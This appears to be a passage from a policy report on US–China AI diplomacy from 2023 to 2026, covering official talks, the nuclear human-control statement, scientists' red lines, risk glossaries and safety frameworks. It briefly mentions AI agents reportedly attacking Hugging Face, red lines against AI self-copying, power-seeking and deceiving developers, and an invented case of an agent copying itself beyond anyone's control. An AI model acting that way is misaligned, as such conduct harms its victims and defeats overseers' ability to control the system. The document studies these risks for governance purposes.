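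CNAS developed the incidents agreement further in a March 2024 report. A $100,000 grant from the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Christian Ruhl manages, funded the work, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Breaking Defense reports that experts who played a wargame for the project concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for uncrewed craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Following such protocols alone makes sense for preventing collisions, since a drone that moves predictably is easier for anyone to avoid, but it makes less sense for a rule against firing first, which could put that side at a disadvantage.

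### From weapons to frontier models

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on models like those behind ChatGPT, which private companies had built and anyone could use. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped write the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which describe measures that either governments or companies could carry out.

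Governments could use hotlines to ask who or what had caused a military escalation. Companies and governments could report incidents to a shared database, perhaps run by a body like the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. Developers could publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and safety test results. They could also mark AI-made content so that a forged video would be easier to expose in a crisis. Developers could attack each other's models to find weaknesses, rehearse emergencies together and share the tests they use.

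Shoker and colleagues use a 1988 disaster to illustrate the problem of telling human error from machine error. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but said nothing because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment. If an Iranian official had called Washington that day to ask whether a person or a machine was responsible, there would have been no simple answer.

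Participants could not settle what should count as an incident. They distinguished the discovery that a model has a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical weapon, from large-scale misuse of a model, for example to spread disinformation. These call for different reports. A company may discover a dangerous ability in its own laboratory before anyone has been harmed, and reporting it would reveal what its newest model can do. Large-scale misuse may already be visible to everyone.

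They also left out cyber risks, saying that the subject had its own forums and needed separate treatment. That omission looks unfortunate now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, in 2026. OpenAI had hosted the workshop, and Hugging Face had employed two of the authors.

The proceedings give a more optimistic view of sharing safety work than Horowitz and Scharre do. The proceedings treat a model's performance and its safety as separate lines of research, so companies can share safety research and keep performance research secret. That separation holds fairly well for a method of marking AI-generated images, but less well for reliability, which an army wants in a weapon as much as a safety engineer does.

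In June 2024, Ruhl published a proposal that covered both civilian and military AI systems. The United States and China would open an AI hotline or agree to discuss AI incidents over their existing hotlines. They would also sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" based on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches, and the new one could require each government to notify the other of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies to tell the US government about the largest training runs.

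Ruhl favored these measures partly because the two governments could begin without touching delicate subjects such as American export controls on advanced chips. That is true of the hotline but much less so of the notices, because a country that announces its largest training runs reveals something about how many advanced chips it has, the number the controls are meant to limit. Such notices would also be harder to check than launch notices, because a data center may look the same from above whatever is running inside. An agreement modeled on the one from 1971 would have the same weak notification threshold unless the drafters set a stronger one.

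### The agreement to talk

Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, two weeks after both governments attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the same agreement without mentioning safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and noted that nobody had said what form the talks would take.

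It took six months to arrange a meeting. Shortly before it, an American official ruled out the two things China might have wanted most. According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, the official said that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint research on frontier AI, and that American policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation". A second official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that one reason to meet was that Washington would have more credibility with much of the world on AI safety if it seemed to be engaging seriously with China.

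### Geneva, May 14, 2024

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry.

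The two governments issued separate accounts afterward. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the Chinese account in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A meeting on AI risk and safety | The first meeting of an "inter-governmental dialogue" |
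| What they discussed | Each side's approach to safety and risk management | Risks, global governance and ways to promote AI's development |
| Basis for international rules | Global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | The United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| What should follow | Open lines of communication on AI risk | Carrying out what the two presidents had agreed |

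Each government left the other's complaint out of its account. The two governments agreed that AI brings benefits and risks, but neither account mentions a hotline, a way to report incidents or a date for another meeting. The Chinese wording did imply that there would be another meeting.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the meeting, as expected, produced no decisions or joint statement. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated a fuller Chinese account, reached a similar judgment. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) still saw the talks as an important precedent and suggested that the next talks cover human control of nuclear weapons.

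### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, adopted on March 21, called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI that would help with economic development, and covered only non-military uses. The Chinese resolution, adopted on July 1, dealt with helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. It also called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that China could use against export controls. Both resolutions passed without a vote and are not binding.

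The resolutions match what the two delegations had said in Geneva. The United States wanted other countries to accept its idea of safe AI, and China wanted AI discussed at the UN and treated as a question of access to technology. The two governments gave up very little by sponsoring each other's text. Their sponsorship does show that their diplomats could agree on wording about civilian AI during a dispute over chips, as long as the wording didn't require any specific action.

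### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that military AI should be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reports that the official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

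These words record a shared opinion and create no legal duty. They appear in each government's summary of a conversation, not in a document that the presidents signed. Taken as a political promise, they commit each side to keeping a human in charge of one decision. The table applies the words to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Consistent with the Lima words? |
|---|---|
| An AI system launches nuclear weapons when no human has decided to use them | No |
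| A leader switches on a dead hand in advance, and it later launches by itself | Unclear |
| An AI warning system wrongly reports an attack, and a leader orders retaliation | Yes |
| A leader orders a strike, and AI chooses the targets | Probably |
| An autonomous drone sinks a ship with conventional weapons | Yes, though perhaps not "prudent" |

The second case is unclear because "human control" has no definition. A government could say the leader who switched on the system made the decision. Horowitz and Scharre's proposal explicitly excluded automatic triggers, but the Lima wording does not.

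The third case is probably the most dangerous gap. A leader with only a few minutes to respond to a warning may have little choice but to believe it. Their control over the decision is then only formal, and the Vincennes also had a human in control. American policy already went further than the Lima wording. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But the 2021 commission had wanted AI to assist with early warning because it might catch false alarms that a single sensor would miss. A ban on AI in warning systems would therefore have had real drawbacks, and neither government seems to have proposed one.

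The Lima statement also has no verification, no duty to report a malfunction and no schedule for further talks. Apart from a general sentence about AI safety, it does not cover civilian frontier models.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement the first of its kind by the two countries and a basic principle to build on, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a larger risk in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas.

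The best argument that the statement mattered is that China had resisted it. Chinese Track 2 participants had been hesitant before 2021, and a reporter reminded Sullivan that Beijing had recently declined to join a text from a Seoul conference that dealt with AI and nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. When reporters asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now. But China may simply have accepted a narrow sentence after refusing a longer text, and there is no public evidence that either country changed how it runs its nuclear forces.

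Of the measures analysts had proposed since 2019, the two governments jointly adopted only this one in these years. It was one of the older, military proposals.

### Why there was no second meeting

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Geneva channel failed to survive the change of American administration mainly because generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran it. It argues that the talks would have been more durable if they had been run by institutions that could test frontier models and had authority over them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives a nearly opposite account, in which the Americans sent technical experts and met Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

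Neither account fully matches the lists of participants. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, so they were more specialized than most diplomats, but testing models was not their job. Yang was a regional diplomat, as Brookings implies, but several Chinese technology agencies also sent people. Brookings also writes that the meeting focused on military applications, which is hard to reconcile with the announced agenda and the absence of defense ministries.

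Staffing may explain why the meeting was vague, but it is a weak explanation for why the talks stopped. Diplomats without technical training have kept many other dialogues going for years. A team of model testers would also have needed permission to continue, and in 2024 they would have had hardly any technical work to do because the United States had ruled out collaboration.

The change of administration better explains the timing. Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Center's position at the State Department ended with the transition. In Lima, Sullivan had said he had no assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement or anything else the two leaders had discussed. The Geneva talks were based on one sentence from a summit, with no treaty or permanent office to sustain them, so the new administration could end them by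 not arranging another meeting.

The two governments held no second meeting in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. This suggests that neither was in a hurry, though the gap may not mean much, since the first meeting had taken six months to arrange and an American election fell in between.

Export controls gave China a reason not to hurry. Chinese officials objected to them in Geneva, and Xi did so again in his opening remarks in Lima, where he criticized "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Beijing could reasonably wonder why it should work on AI safety with a country that was trying to keep it from building AI. The controls made the talks less valuable to Beijing but did not prevent them. A year after the United States imposed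 its main chip controls in October 2022, China agreed at Woodside to hold the talks, and it later agreed to the Lima statement while the controls were still in force.

The two governments' different aims seem to me a deeper cause than any of these. In a single meeting, Washington could raise its concerns about Chinese uses of AI and show other countries that it was willing to talk, while Beijing could protest against the controls and promote the UN. Neither had a task that needed a second meeting. The American and Soviet navies met every year because they had the past year's incidents to review, but the Geneva meeting left nothing similar to review. So the channel probably had little to do, and the change of administration then removed the people who might have found more for it to do.

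Official contact in 2025 was mostly about trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American negotiators, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The Chinese account of that meeting listed AI among the fields where the two countries could cooperate, but the two governments held no AI dialogue that year. Biden's officials had refused to negotiate over chip controls, but in 2025 the two sides bargained over them. In April the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in the summer it agreed to allow them again. No AI safety talks followed either decision, which is weak further evidence that export controls were not the main obstacle to such talks.

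## Unofficial AI dialogues and shared risk frameworks, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held one meeting devoted to AI between 2023 and the end of 2025. Scientists and policy experts from the two countries met many times in those years, and some signed joint statements far more detailed than anything their governments had agreed to.

### Five statements by scientists

The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) names the conveners as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants argue in private, as at Pugwash, but publish a statement after each meeting.

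| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, and a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, covering self-copying or self-improvement without human approval, seeking undue power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these |
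| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between national safety authorities, evidence of safety before deployment, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines for AI behavior, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint work by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors |

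Most of the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concern what a system can do. For example, no AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Developers would have to show, by testing or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross these lines. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have had much of this ability, whether or not the damage was serious enough to count. In Shanghai, the signatories instead asked for red lines on behavior. Outsiders can check behavior more easily than ability, but sometimes only after the harm is done.

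The statements' main concern also changed. At Ditchley Park, the scientists wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. Later, in London, they were most concerned that people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They mentioned loss of control mainly as a future risk.

Their requests became more modest too. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, called for an international body that could eventually enforce common standards, for instance by making market access depend on compliance. In London, the signatories mostly asked leading AI countries to build their own testing capacity, share signs of attacks and coordinate on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their one stricter request was for a legal compact to set the level of cyber ability at which a developer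 must test a model before release and perhaps delay it.

Concentrating on terrorists and criminals makes agreement easier, since neither government wants them to have such weapons, but it leaves out what the two governments might do to each other. The London statement, published in English and Chinese by the institute that Zhang founded (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), also defines "non-state actor" differently in each language. In the English version, non-state actors are individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In the Chinese version, they are actors without government authorization. A private company that hacks for a security ministry could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one, and the United States has often accused China of using such contractors. The difference may only be a loose translation, because the two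 versions also give different figures for the money at stake (trillions of dollars in English, hundreds of billions in Chinese).

The signatories included people with influence over frontier AI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research as signatories in Beijing, and the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman as a signatory in Venice and Shanghai. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute that helps set AI standards, also signed in Shanghai. No serving American official appears on the lists from the first four meetings, so the Chinese signatories were somewhat closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, as at the American–Soviet meetings of the 1960s.

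### Two glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a narrower Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They met in third countries and, during the pandemic, online.

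Early on, the participants could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms (Brookings, 2025). Each team therefore wrote its own glossary, and they published the first versions in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The definitions are unofficial and do not bind either government.

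The two sides' definitions of "loss of control" show why the exercise was useful. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since expanded, defines it as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese definition comes from Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI, so he wrote one that applies if either the system does not operate according to the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Li also quotes a Chinese government-backed framework that uses the term for dangerous knowledge. Under that usage, terrorists learning from a model how to make a weapon is an example of "loss of control" over that knowledge. The table applies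 these meanings to three invented cases.

| Invented case | Loss of control in the American glossary? | Loss of control in the Chinese texts? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent copies itself onto other companies' servers and nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes |
| A trading program buys the wrong shares because of a bug, and an engineer switches it off | No | Yes, if read literally |
| A terrorist gets weapons advice from a model that its developer can still shut down | No, this is misuse | Yes, over weapons knowledge |

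If the two governments promised to report every "loss of control" without defining the term, Beijing could reasonably expect to be told about events that Washington never meant to include. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the talks, told China Daily that they were partly meant to understand why the two sides define things differently.

The American glossary's definition of a catastrophic danger would also work badly as a notification threshold. A danger counts as catastrophic only if at least a fifth of a country's people would suffer lasting harm, or if at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment would become unusable at once. A fifth of the US population is about 68 million people, so an engineered epidemic that killed ten million Americans and did no other lasting damage would not qualify.

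### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, a Beijing organization led by Brian Tse, connects many of these efforts. Tse signed the Shanghai statement. The organization publishes English reports on AI safety in China and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. At the July 2025 conference, it also joined the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centers in holding a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

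Concordia has a stake in showing that Chinese institutions take AI safety seriously, but it also reports evidence to the contrary. By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments. Concordia pointed out that the revised commitments no longer mentioned AI agents and did not define the "frontier" risks companies were supposed to prevent, and that companies' disclosures about their safety work were still generic. Foreign officials who cannot read the Chinese originals would learn more from these details than from a list of signatories.

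### Biological misuse in three frameworks

Statements of concern are easier to sign than rules for what a developer must do. Three documents from 2025 allow a closer comparison of such rules. In July, Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state-backed research center, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. In September, two bodies under China's internet regulator, one responsible for technical standards and the other for computer emergencies, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Google DeepMind issued version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* the same month.

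All three cover the danger that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon.

| | Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it defines the danger | Extremists or terrorists gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons | A model contributes to biological or chemical harm, judged by its setting, the likely attacker and its abilities | A model helps someone develop or use a biological or other mass-casualty weapon |
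| Threshold | No specific level of ability | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm |
| What should follow | Developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training | Tighter safeguards and controlled deployment past the yellow line, suspension past the red line | Stronger security for the model, and a safety argument that the company must approve before release |
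| Legal force | None | None | None |

Suppose a new model can guide a biology graduate through the hardest steps of growing a dangerous virus. Google DeepMind would assess how much extra harm such graduates could cause, and would hold back general release until it had adequate safeguards. The Shanghai researchers would place the model in a yellow or red zone and might suspend work on it. Under Framework 2.0, the developer should have removed the dangerous material from the training data, but the framework sets no test for whether enough of it was gone. It does include a general grading system, based on an AI system's intelligence, its uses and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the grading system as still rather high-level and expect regulators and standards bodies to fill in the details.

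On this risk, the two laboratories' frameworks resemble each other more than either resembles Framework 2.0. Both use a threshold that a tester can try to measure, with warnings before the most serious level. Framework 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, each with suggested remedies, for Chinese regulators and companies to develop.

The remedies probably differ partly because developers release their models differently. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor its use or refuse access, so filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards left. Google runs its strongest models on its own computers and can monitor users. The London signatories recommended both approaches, each for the kind of model it suits, and warned that filtering training data would not be enough in the long run.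 An American negotiator who asked China to copy American access controls would therefore be asking many Chinese companies to change how they do business.

The Shanghai laboratory also tested 18 models against its lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and they thought a firmer conclusion needed more detailed study. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment the following February, covering five risks and leaving out biology. The laboratory may still test for biological risk privately, but outsiders had less information in 2026 than in 2025 about how a leading Chinese institution measures it.

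### Which subjects are safe to discuss?

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages. It sorted their contents by type of risk and approach to governance, and found strong or moderate overlap on transparency, the reliability of AI systems, the need to consult many kinds of stakeholders, and the use of AI to improve safety.

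These are mostly everyday concerns, unlike the catastrophes that dominate the IDAIS statements. The documents predate Framework 2.0, which has more on weapons and loss of control than its predecessor, so a new comparison might find more overlap on extreme risks. However, counting shared topics can overstate agreement, because two governments can both write that AI should be reliable while one is thinking of hospital software and the other of drones.

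Some topics that both sides care about may be unsafe to work on together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. This is plausible, since a protocol for storing test results securely reveals little to a rival about how to build a stronger model, but the conclusion rests on an analysis of likely risks, not on a record of joint projects. Neither paper is fully independent of the dialogues, because Saad Siddiqui worked on both and is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS.

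*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference in Singapore, divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Its contributors suggested that competitors could share work in areas of mutual interest, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The second edition, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), followed a meeting in May 2026. Its contributors, who took part as individuals, included researchers from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Their participation shows that this research is considered respectable on both sides, but it doesn't show that anyone will share results, because agreeing on a research agenda commits a company or government to almost nothing.

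The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, provides a shared body of evidence rather than a list of priorities. More than 100 experts reviewed existing research for the 2026 edition, published in February. It notes that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, cites the report in arguing to Chinese and American readers that cyberattacks and biological misuse deserve joint attention. The US government backed the previous edition but not the 2026 one, TIME reported.

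Biological danger is hard to study in public. Researchers who test whether AI helps with weapons, or publish the results, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaty banning biological weapons, according to a passage of the report quoted by ASIS International. Much of the relevant data is also classified. Experts from rival countries can compare definitions and procedures fairly freely, but they may be unable to compare the test results that would show whether their thresholds match.

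### How much do they agree?

The boldest claim of convergence comes from *The Essential Convergence* (July 2026), in which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, compared laws, draft laws and safety frameworks from several countries. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the group found that policymakers in very different systems repeatedly raise four dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot reliably control. The group also sees growing agreement on testing models before release, reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours, and using computing power as a criterion for which models need extra scrutiny.

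The list of dangers is well supported. All four appear in the Shanghai framework and, in some form, in Google DeepMind's. Framework 2.0 covers weapons and loss of control. Xiao writes that experts on both sides of the Track 2 talks have similar concerns, whatever their politics.

Agreement on computing power looks much weaker. The proposed line is 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The GCSP article attributes a tier near 10²⁶ to the Chinese standards body behind Framework 2.0, but none of the three grading factors that Sheehan and Singer describe is an amount of computing power. A fixed line would also need regular revision, and the group wants it reviewed as methods improve. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵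 two years later. It would then fall well below the line with the same dangerous abilities.

Critics object more fundamentally that "AI safety" means something else in Chinese practice. Companies must file chatbots with the internet regulator before releasing them to the public, and the regulator's standards cover political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a user asking a chatbot to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. That subject falls under "undermining national unity" in sample test questions for Chinese models. Some companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments make models that must meet these standards.

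Control of political content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so, as Sheehan and Singer acknowledge. They still think the newer concern about weapons and loss of control is real, because Framework 2.0 seems to be written mainly for Chinese officials and companies. Its sponsors released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN meetings a week later, and the previous version led to standards. A government can want both to censor chatbots and to keep terrorists from making a virus. American negotiators would need to name the particular danger, though, because an agreement to cooperate on "AI safety" in general could cover things that Washington would never help with.

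The scientists who agreed in London may not be able to persuade their governments, so they have settled less of the problem than their statement might suggest. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions collected before a 2026 UN meeting on AI, governments put helping countries build their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Asia Society describes a similar gap inside both the United States and China, where the people who know most about testing frontier models mostly lack the authority to decide what happens to those models.

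Technical exchange can also help a rival, especially on cyberattacks. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs American security agencies to test models' cyber abilities against a benchmark. The benchmark is classified, partly because its thresholds could reveal what the United States can do. American complaints about Chinese hacking make cyberattacks even harder to discuss. Asia Society therefore thinks early technical talks would be easier on biological and nuclear misuse, since neither country wants others to gain such abilities.

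US work on preventing nuclear misuse of AI shows how such an exchange might be limited. Since April 2024, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting, and the two have built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic shares the method with other developers through an industry group. As with the locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, the Americans could explain to Chinese developers what the filter is for and how such filters work without handing over the list of questions it blocks, since that list would reveal what matters in building a bomb.

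### Ideas that may have reached policy

The dialogues' clearest influence has been through Chinese institutions. The Carnegie Endowment traces the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, back to a small group of scientists who began raising AI risks in the late 2010s. They gained standing partly by joining international meetings and statements. In July 2025 an official of China's economic planning commission said publicly that several institutions had founded the association with government support. The founders also had domestic priorities, so the scientists' foreign contacts were one influence among several.

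The idea of setting warning lines ahead of red lines may have passed from Shanghai AI Laboratory to the unofficial dialogues. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024. Two months later the Venice signatories, including two of the laboratory's researchers, asked for early-warning thresholds. One of the two researchers, Lu Chaochao, later helped write the laboratory's 2026 risk assessment. But Western developers already had similar thresholds in their own policies, so it is unclear who borrowed from whom.

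Human control over nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an idea that passed from the talks into an agreement between the two governments. In *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, Brookings lists agreement on its importance among the achievements of its dialogue with Tsinghua. Xi affirmed the principle in Lima in 2024, after earlier hesitation among Chinese Track 2 participants. But American officials had been pressing for the same commitment through their own channels, and no public document shows that a Chinese official changed position because of the Track 2 talks.

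Discussion of misuse by terrorists followed a similar course in 2026. Brookings and CISS discussed it in Munich in February, according to Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026, in Chinese). The IDAIS scientists made it their main subject in April. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The unofficial dialogues may have influenced this plan, but governments have worried about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction for decades and hardly needed scientists to suggest the connection to AI.

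Experts may also be passing on ideas that officials already hold. On September 24, 2026, as Xi arrived in the United States, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* quoted Sun Chenghao of CISS on a possible arrangement between the two governments. Sun suggested naming the responsible departments, clarifying which incidents require notification, and holding regular talks between officials and technical experts. The two governments agreed that month to set up an incident channel. Sun's advice was published too late to have shaped the agreement much, and he may have known what the negotiators were considering.

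## Middle powers and multilateral forums, 2023 to 2026

Middle powers, like scholars, can help two rival governments talk. A middle power here is a state other than the United States or China that has diplomatic, technical or economic influence. It can host the rivals' meetings, carry messages between them, or test AI systems that neither would let the other examine. Several middle powers can also form a coalition and use something both rivals need as leverage.

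### Pakistan's part in 1971

Pakistan carried the messages that led to President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, and the American invasion of Cambodia in the spring of 1970 had disrupted their diplomats' talks in Warsaw. That October Nixon asked Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, to tell Beijing that he would send a personal representative for secret talks. *Who Invited Whom?* (Rodman, 1971), a chronology written for Henry Kissinger, records Premier Zhou Enlai's reply of December 9 that he would welcome an envoy to discuss an American withdrawal from Taiwan.

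Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing on July 9, 1971. His cover story was that he had a stomach illness and had accepted Yahya's offer of a day's rest at a mountain resort, according to the US State Department's *South Asia Crisis, 1971*. The News' *The general who opened China* reports that only three people in Pakistan knew the full secret.

Pakistan was useful mainly because both governments trusted it. It was an American ally, and Zhou attached importance to Nixon's message because it had come "from a Head thru a Head to a Head" and because Pakistan was a great friend of China. Pakistan did not have to persuade anyone, because months before Nixon's request the American ambassador in Warsaw had suggested sending a representative to Beijing and the Chinese had agreed to receive one. The declassified records edited by Burr (2002) show that Kissinger was also trying Romania and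 an old friend in Paris. Romania's ambassador brought a similar invitation in January 1971, so Nixon would probably have reached Beijing without Pakistan, though perhaps later.

The channel was slow. Nixon's reply to Zhou took almost three weeks to reach Beijing, and the messages of April and May 1971 took two to seven days. That was fast enough to arrange a visit, but too slow to explain a cyberattack in progress.

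A government that needs a go-between may also have to overlook what the go-between does. In the spring of 1971, Yahya's army was violently suppressing East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh that December. On April 28, the day after Pakistan's ambassador delivered another invitation from Zhou, Nixon wrote on a decision paper, "Don't squeeze Yahya at this time". *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002) reproduces the note.

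### What the summit hosts obtained

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The declaration did not require anyone to test models, report incidents or delay releases.

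Two other results may have mattered more. Britain set up the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and commissioned a scientific report from Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. That report became the International AI Safety Report.

The Bletchley summit in 2023 was the first in a series of AI summits. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea and France would host the next two, and India hosted the one after that in February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series on military AI. The table shows whether the United States and China endorsed the main government text at each meeting, which for Seoul in May 2024 is the ministers' statement.

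| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
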